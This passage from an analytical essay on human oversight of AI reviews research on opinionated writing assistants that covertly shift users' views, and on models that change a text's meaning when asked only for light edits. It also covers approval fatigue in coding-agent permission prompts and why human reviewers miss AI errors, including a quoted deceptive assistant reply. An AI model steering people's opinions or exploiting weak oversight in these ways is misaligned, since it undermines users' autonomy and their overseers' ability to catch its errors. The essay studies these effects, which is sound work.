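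|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4% |
| 16 | 4 | 15% |
| 69 | 6.1 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 63% |

If the odds are the same at each of twenty steps, someone choosing from menus of four options has a 45% chance of never seeing the one they would have liked best, and they can't tell from the screen that it was missing.

People also seldom reach the ceiling, which assumes they pick every option equally often. Someone who takes the first of four suggestions 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the others supplies about 0.6 bits per choice, or 13 bits over twenty choices.

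### When one choice settles everything

One reply is that bits don't measure importance. A patient can refuse an operation with one bit, and an editor can reject an article with one bit even though the writer supplied thousands. Someone who asks a model for a resignation letter rather than a request for a pay rise has settled nearly everything that matters about the letter, and may not care which words the model uses.

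That reply is right when the person's few bits decide the things they care about. But choosing among options, however carefully, can't change what they all share. Suppose a head teacher has decided to close the school's swimming pool, asks a model for four letters to parents, and picks the kindest. If all four promise to review the decision next year, which the head had never considered, the promise stays in whichever letter the head picks. The head could have struck it out, but only by noticing it and asking whether the school meant it.

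A veto is also better at keeping bad results out than at bringing good ones in. If only 1% of drafts are what the head wants, finding one will take 100 readings on average, and most people would settle for something else much sooner. So the reply works well for choosing a goal or stopping a wrong course, as long as the person has reasons of their own and can accept the result of saying no. It is much weaker for everything in between, where the model does most of its work.

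### Influence before the choice

So far the person has come to the menu already knowing what they want. Two accounts of working with AI question this.

The first is "System 0", Chiriatti and colleagues' idea that AI shapes thinking before conscious thought begins. The name places AI ahead of what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A recruiter may carefully weigh 12 applications that a program selected from 400, but can't learn anything about the other 388 by doing so.

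Gutoreva and colleagues argue that conventional oversight can't reach this level. That seems too strong for the recruiter, who could pull 20 of the rejected applications at random and read them. The claim is closer to true for a chatbot's answer, because the user has no list of the considerations the model left out and would have to search for them elsewhere without knowing what to look for.

In the other account, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe "midtended" cognition, in which the machine contributes while the person is still forming the intention. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is "too...", and then searches for a word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion and lacked only the word. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI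 to make such offers more and more often.

Their definition involves a person, a generative system and a product, such as a text. Midtension occurs when the system's contributions become part of how the person intentionally makes the product, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. They describe this as two nested loops, one in which the person writes, reads the text so far and revises, and another in which the model extends the text word by word. The person has to adopt what the model adds, so running both loops side by side isn't enough.

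The closeness of the arrangement has two dimensions. *Depth* is the size of the pieces that person and machine exchange, from a finished work, through sentences and words, down to single letters and, in principle, brain signals. *Width* is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Asking a chatbot for a complete picture and getting one is something like a conversation. Midtension begins when the pieces are smaller than a complete work, as with autocomplete. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare midtension to pottery with clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

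They list several reasons why people adopt a suggestion. It may be what the person was about to write, or what they would have found with more research. The person may also adopt it out of "trust, laziness or fear" that their own work is worse. People can feel the same sense of authorship in each case, so that feeling doesn't show whether the model supplied the opinion or only a word for it. Nobody could tell from a single conversation about Deleuze, but researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to assistants that lean different ways and then comparing what the groups believe.

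### Suggestions that lean one way

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that favoured one side. Afterwards the writers took a survey of their attitudes, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. Both the posts and the writers' survey answers moved towards the assistant's side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote alone.

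Sterling Williams-Ceci and a team that included several of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up of two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, this group ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. That result is harder to dismiss because people who reject every suggestion are, if anything, more likely to have disagreed with that position from the start.

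Someone who changes their mind because an assistant showed them a good new argument hasn't lost control of anything. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore gave a third group the assistant's arguments as a plain list before they wrote. The list shifted opinions less than the autocomplete did. Since both groups saw the arguments, writing alongside the suggestions must have added to the shift. The experiments don't show why. People may infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, adjust their opinions to match it, or have one side's points freshest in mind.

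In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then watch a replay of the session and explain what they had been thinking at each point. Suggestions appeared after a writer paused for a second or two, usually while the writer was still working out what to say next. One participant described stopping to compose a thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

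From then on, writers asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion rather than what they thought, and this was an easy test for a suggestion to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined the topic. Two participants said that after about four sentences they began to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

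Bhat and colleagues then went back to 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had a suggestion on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds, whereas people who wrote alone would have had one for only 72 seconds if suggestions had appeared at the same kind of pause. The writers with an assistant probably spent the extra time reading and judging the suggestions. Their essays also followed the topics of the suggestions. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connection, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

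The writers felt in control throughout because they could, in fact, refuse or change anything. But the assistant determined which ideas to show them, and that power stays with the machine when people choose among its suggestions.

These sessions are the 2023 data again, so they can explain the earlier result but not confirm it. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) provides evidence from a different group. In that study, 672 people assessed two applicants for a financial analyst job, "John" and "Jennifer", with autocomplete from GPT-4o. Participants who saw neutral suggestions recommended a lower salary for Jennifer than for John. Those whose suggestions described Jennifer with words such as "decisive" and "analytical" rated her as more competent, and the salaries they recommended for the two didn't differ significantly. However, they were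 less keen to work with her, and the effect on whom they would hire was not statistically significant. Participants mostly didn't notice the slant and praised the tool as helpful.

Many people would welcome this change in salaries. But Liu and colleagues chose its direction, and the people who recommended the salaries didn't know anyone had chosen it.

In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured opinions soon after the writing. Nobody knows whether the shifts last for months or add up over years of use. The assistants also ran on models that are now old. A newer model might be less biased, or it might be just as biased and write more persuasively.

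### Do warnings help?

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, telling people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, Dolan reports. The researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others immediately after it.

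Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other studies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells, and a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

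The difference may lie in what people can do with the warning. Someone who doubts a label can look at the cells again, and someone in a conversation can see which words are the chatbot's and discount them. A writer who knows that autocomplete leans one way can't check for the bias like this, because each suggestion may be reasonable on its own. The bias is in which suggestions appear, and the writer doesn't see the ones left out. This explanation is a guess, but it would also account for people who rejected every suggestion and shifted anyway.

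### Approving words that say something else

Real assistants don't usually have instructions to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what people approve when the model has no such instructions. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

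Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. In 63% of 4,503 cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. About half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know about the AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted text to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, than the writers' own paragraphs made them seem. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable it would be for AI to make them look more extreme, the average answer was 35 out of 100. In a later study, the researchers showed people a disclaimer about such effects before they edited and again before they chose, but it had no reliable effect on their edits or choices.

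A writer could object that their own paragraph understated their opinion. The comparison can't rule this out, because it measures the difference between two texts, not between a text and what the writer believed. But the writers approved a side effect they said they didn't want, so their approval is poor evidence that the text matched their aims in that respect.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to remove the exaggeration. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't help. They cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4 by generating several paragraphs and having another program, trained on readers' ratings, pick the one whose position looked closest to the writer's. Choosing among suggestions can therefore steer a text quite well when the chooser looks for the right thing. The writers had been looking for something else, probably clarity and confidence, and they preferred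 the AI's version less often after the correction (49% of the time, down from 59%).

AI models can change what a text says even when asked only for light edits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America may not be ready for them because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The sentence kept its conclusion, but the reason it gave now supported the opposite one. A student who checked the new version only for grammar would have found nothing wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report a similar problem with social media posts.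 Models changed the direction of the posts despite instructions to keep their meaning.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and found nearly 70% more neutral essays among those who relied heavily on a model. This figure deserves less weight because, although the researchers decided at random who could use the model, the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been more likely to let it write the essay.

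### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent proposes actions instead of sentences, and it may propose hundreds in an afternoon. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval or interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how these habits vary with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

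That is plausible, but the numbers fit other explanations too. A person who approves each action can refuse one at the prompt. Once they switch the prompts off, they can refuse only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if they object no more often. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

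Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence that the lost approvals were worth little. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, each answer carries at most about 0.19 bits of information on average. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's engineers call this "approval fatigue".

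The testers were working in an artificial environment, and developers might take more care with their own code. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half, so a person loses very little control by giving up approvals of this kind. Since August 2026, most individual users have had an automatic check instead of the prompts, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

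Interruptions don't necessarily make up for them. In the usage data, users interrupt 9% of turns, but the data don't include how many turns deserved an interruption. If 10% of turns go wrong, a user who interrupts 9% may be catching nearly all the trouble, but if 30% go wrong, the same user is missing at least two-thirds of it.

Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, long enough that the user may stop watching. An interruption also usually comes after the agent has done something, so it can help with an edited file but not with an email that has already been sent. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its wider customer base as irreversible. At that rate, about 8 of every 1,000 actions an agent takes can't be undone. Approval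 in advance still makes sense for those actions, provided there are few enough of them for people to read.

With the automatic check, a machine judges danger instead of the person, which probably serves most users' aims better than their own clicking did. But the check looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, so a harmless program that solves the wrong problem would pass.

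Users seem better at judging whether the agent is solving the right problem than at checking individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan is short and comes before the work, and a person can judge it against what they want without checking every command. This is the best sign in the data that asking for fewer approvals can put users' control where it is more useful.

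A plan is still the agent's proposal, though. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35%) is to offer the user a choice between approaches, and those choices include only approaches it thought of. When users interrupt, their most common reason (32%) is to supply technical context or corrections that the agent lacked, which adds something that wasn't among its suggestions. By a rough estimate, 200 routine approvals carry about 39 bits of information, while a user who rejects a plan and explains what is wrong with it in 30 words supplies about 180 bits.

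## Do people assisted by AI still catch its errors?

A person checking an AI's answers improves the result only by catching some of the AI's mistakes. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This can happen only if the two make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose answer to use.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for both conditions in tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. They collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from 416 paid online workers, who were not experts. For each question, the workers judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, or what is true of a particular culture. Three people answered each question, and their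 most common answer counted as the answer of a "committee". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions.

### Errors that only people catch

Working alone, the committees got 62.5% of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3%. These two figures can't show whether people and model fail on the same questions, so Shi and colleagues divided the questions by who was right. For every 1,000 questions, the results were:

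| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong the *opportunity*. The *risk* is the 15.5% on which trusting people would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would score

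65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The selector's advantage over the better of the two sources equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. If the risk were zero, for example, people would be right on everything the model gets right, so their answers alone would be as accurate as the selector's.

People and models also make less similar mistakes than two models do. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful, as one would expect when its errors are less correlated with the model's.

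The 78.0% ceiling is still generous, because it includes lucky answers. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the questions the model gets wrong, and a perfect selector would choose the coin's answer each time it was right. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, since Shi and colleagues required only 90% of them to be accurate. But luck can't explain everything. On one group of household tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. The committees were more cautious in general, and also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted.

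### What changed when the model helped

Shi and colleagues then gave people two kinds of help. In *Top-N assistance*, Sonnet proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason. People saw the answers in random order and weren't told how confident Sonnet was in each, to discourage them from simply picking its top answer.

In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini stated the aim of a question and split the question into smaller ones. It answered each of these several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left people to answer the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for people to review.

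Overall accuracy barely moved, but the picture is different once the questions are divided by whether the model was right on its own:

| Committee | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
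| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

For every 1,000 questions, people with Sonnet's help gave about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but someone who already has Sonnet's answers gains nothing from the 48 and loses about 56 corrections that only the people would have made.

The published figures imply that the correlation between people's errors and the model's rose with AI assistance from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. The errors of a committee of three assisted people were therefore about as similar to the model's as a second model's would have been.

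The reasons given with the candidate answers seem to have persuaded people even when those reasons were wrong. The questions about deception and preferred replies each have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and the right answer was listed beside it, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time for deception and 16% for replies.

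In one example, an assistant told a user that their demographic was "statistically less likely" to have eating disorders, which presumed that the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three unassisted people judged this reply deceptive, which matched the reference answer. Sonnet favoured the truthful reading and offered the deceptive one as an alternative. Two of the three people who saw both readings chose "truthful".

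The subtasks were supposed to direct people to the parts where Gemini needed their help. But on the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks itself and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

Subtasks could also mislead people even when Gemini's final answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was 24 years after a certain musician's and 60 years after a certain producer's. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but people saw only a series of smaller questions, some already answered. The three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had supplied, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

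Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on 120 questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. Sonnet was far better than people at these questions, so following it helped. On factual questions that usually need a web search, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet couldn't search, so it may have given people a plausible name when they would otherwise have looked for the right one. Assistance also made people more permissive when judging the robot's plans. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

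Shi and colleagues call all these comparisons between assisted and unassisted people observational. They collected the groups in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned. In an early version of the data, the unassisted group had more than twice as many people per question on one set of questions, which made unassisted committees look better until the researchers removed the extra ratings. Each method also used a different model, so any difference between the methods could come from the models instead.

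A difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the main result, though. A less able or less careful group should do worse whether or not the model is right, but both assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as people would if they were following it. Some of the lost corrections were probably lucky guesses, so the loss of real insight may be smaller than it appears in the table.

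### Choosing whose answer to use

One alternative is to leave people unassisted and have a program choose between their answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried programs that took the answer given with more confidence, turned to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, or predicted from both confidence scores who was likely to be right.

They tested these rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source, whether people or the model. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows beforehand which will do better on a set of questions. One rule raised accuracy on held-out questions to 67.9%, compared with 67.0% from using Sonnet for everything. A perfect selector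 would have reached 79.1%.

The rules did poorly mainly because confidence only weakly predicts who is right. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68, and agreement within the human committee 0.64. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule also rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times and the rule settled ties in the model's favour.

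An earlier experiment had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used how often its answers agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

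Help from the AI raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only in the right form. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people became more practised, and help that included the AI's verdict or reasoning began to do harm.

The fact-checkers had two advantages over most of the people in the October study. The AI's low confidence reliably identified sentences that people judged better than the AI did. People could also check many of those sentences against a source, whereas they can't look up whether a chatbot's message was deceptive.

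Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the same division on a wider range of questions. Human committees scored 49.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence added 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

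Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. So this help didn't clearly reduce how often people corrected the model's errors, although it seems to have done so in the October study. But people had little accuracy to lose on such hard questions.

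Splitting questions into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages, where it gave people something specific to look for. It made no difference to how well people detected deception. The model had divided those conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. These comparisons used only 122 questions in total, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

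### Answers that are easy to check

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but a few seconds of addition shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

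In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong, although they opened it on only about half of the puzzles. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

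Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a step, as one does with a calculator. It is closely related to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The effect on accuracy is better evidence, because access to the chatbot was assigned at random. When the chatbot was wrong, access reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a fall of nearly a third. This doesn't show that people stopped thinking, since some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

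The effect persisted under different conditions. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made everyone less accurate, but accuracy was still much higher with good advice than with bad. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Even under these conditions, people who used the chatbot more than once scored 84.8% when it was right and 40.6% when it was wrong.

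The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters for overseeing AI, because an organisation can pay people to be careful but often can't tell them straight away whether they were right, since it relies on their judgment when it doesn't know the answer itself.

Experts also miss AI errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI made a wrong suggestion. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also cite an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI were less careful in reading CVs and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

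Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

### When the machine is the stronger partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the current models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

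The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One pair of tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy shows the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
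| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the AI's suggestion doesn't fit the photograph. But people who can't recognise fake reviews also can't tell when the AI has misclassified one, so when they overrule it, they mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones.

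Combining people and AI worked better for creating something, such as a text or an image, than for choosing between set options. In creative tasks, the two together scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than the better of them alone, though this could be chance. In decision tasks, they scored 0.27 standard deviations lower. This may be because creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

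These experiments used older AI, but their main lesson has become more relevant as models have improved, because more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. In its model, an AI can be so weak that people's mistakes in using it outweigh its help, or so strong that people would do better to leave the decision to it. When much of the person's and the AI's information overlaps, the two together can outperform either alone only between those two points, and this range narrows as the overlap grows. What a person can add to a strong AI therefore depends less on their accuracy than on whether they have information the AI lacks.

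Even simply combining human and AI judgments can improve accuracy when the two draw on different information. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic medical cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Results in forecasting have been less promising. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors generally don't differ from people's in the way needed to improve combined forecasts, and that changing the models' instructions helped little.

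### Why average accuracy misleads in oversight

The October study found a small case of complementarity. On held-out questions, committees with Gemini's subtasks scored 66.5%, better than Gemini alone (64.9%) or unassisted committees (64.6%). An organisation that needs the most accurate final answers might reasonably adopt the method. But across all the questions, the share on which people corrected Gemini fell from 13.2% to about 8%, so the method would be a poor choice for an organisation that wants people to find Gemini's mistakes.

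Overseeing AI is usually closer to the second case. Developers use human ratings to train models and to check whether they behave safely. If raters repeat a model's errors, training can reward those errors, and the ratings will make the model look right.

As models improve, average accuracy also becomes a worse guide to whether people catch their errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and people respond to its help as they did to Sonnet's. Their average accuracy would rise from about 76% to 83%, because following the model is right in nearly all cases, but the number of its errors they catch would fall from about 37 to 21.

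Nobody knows whether those rates would hold for a much stronger model. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models and left out many on which models were already nearly perfect. A better model's remaining errors might be harder for people to see, with or without help, or they might include mistakes that any attentive person would catch. Expert reviewers might also rely more on their own judgment than the online workers did. None of these differences would show up in average accuracy, because if an AI made 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, reviewers who approved everything without reading it would still score 99%.

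## Who understands a result that a person and an AI produced together?

If a reviewer approves 10,000 of an AI's decisions without reading them, and 9,900 are right, the reviewer ends up with 9,900 true beliefs. The reviewer has good grounds for each one, since the AI is right 99% of the time. But most people would hesitate to say the reviewer understands any of the decisions.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this for a similar case that nobody has explained to them. A passenger who hears that the *Royal Majesty* ran aground because an antenna cable came loose knows why it ran aground. To show understanding, the passenger would have to say, for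 example, whether the alarm would have sounded if the autopilot had not kept resetting its own position estimate to match the GPS.

On this account, testimony passes on knowledge much better than it passes on understanding. A listener can take over the conclusion and even the reason for it, but has to develop the abilities for themselves. Other philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, think that understanding why something is so is just knowing why it is so. Whichever view of the word "understanding" is right, people need the abilities on Hills's list to notice when a course is wrong.

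### Can the pair understand if the person doesn't?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which Searle can't read. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out other characters in reply, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he would be running one without understanding any Chinese.

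The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say this shows only that the English speaker notices no understanding. They argue that the memorised program might still understand Chinese, much as a brain understands English although none of its nerve cells does.

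Neither side can settle the matter by experiment, because nobody could memorise such a rulebook. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his book on ship navigation, Hutchins concluded more modestly that the room as a whole has different cognitive properties from the person inside it, which is enough for an account of a cockpit.

Both sides agree that the person in the room doesn't understand the notes, and for control this matters more than whether the room does. Suppose somebody passes in a note saying that the building is on fire, and the rules produce a sensible reply about the nearest exit. The person in the room passes out the reply and stays where he is. He needed to act on the note but didn't understand it, even if the room did. Similarly, a model may have detected a flaw in someone's plan, but that doesn't help the person until they grasp the flaw too.

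### Ninety-nine authors

Long before AI, people produced results together that none of them fully understood. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of a type of short-lived particle. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either each author knew the result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knew it. Either way, modern science doesn't fit the ideal of a person who thinks everything through alone.

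So the problem that nobody understands the whole result isn't unique to working with AI. But Hardwig added that people may rely on experts who rely on other experts only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. A physicist who doubts a number can find the colleague who calculated it. That colleague can explain the method, answer objections and admit a mistake, and would risk their career by making the number up.

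If an AI calculated the number, the physicist can ask it and will often get a clear answer. But the model may generate that answer afterwards, without any record of the original work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. A model also has no career to risk, which matters because people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. Psychologists found this in a 1996 experiment cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

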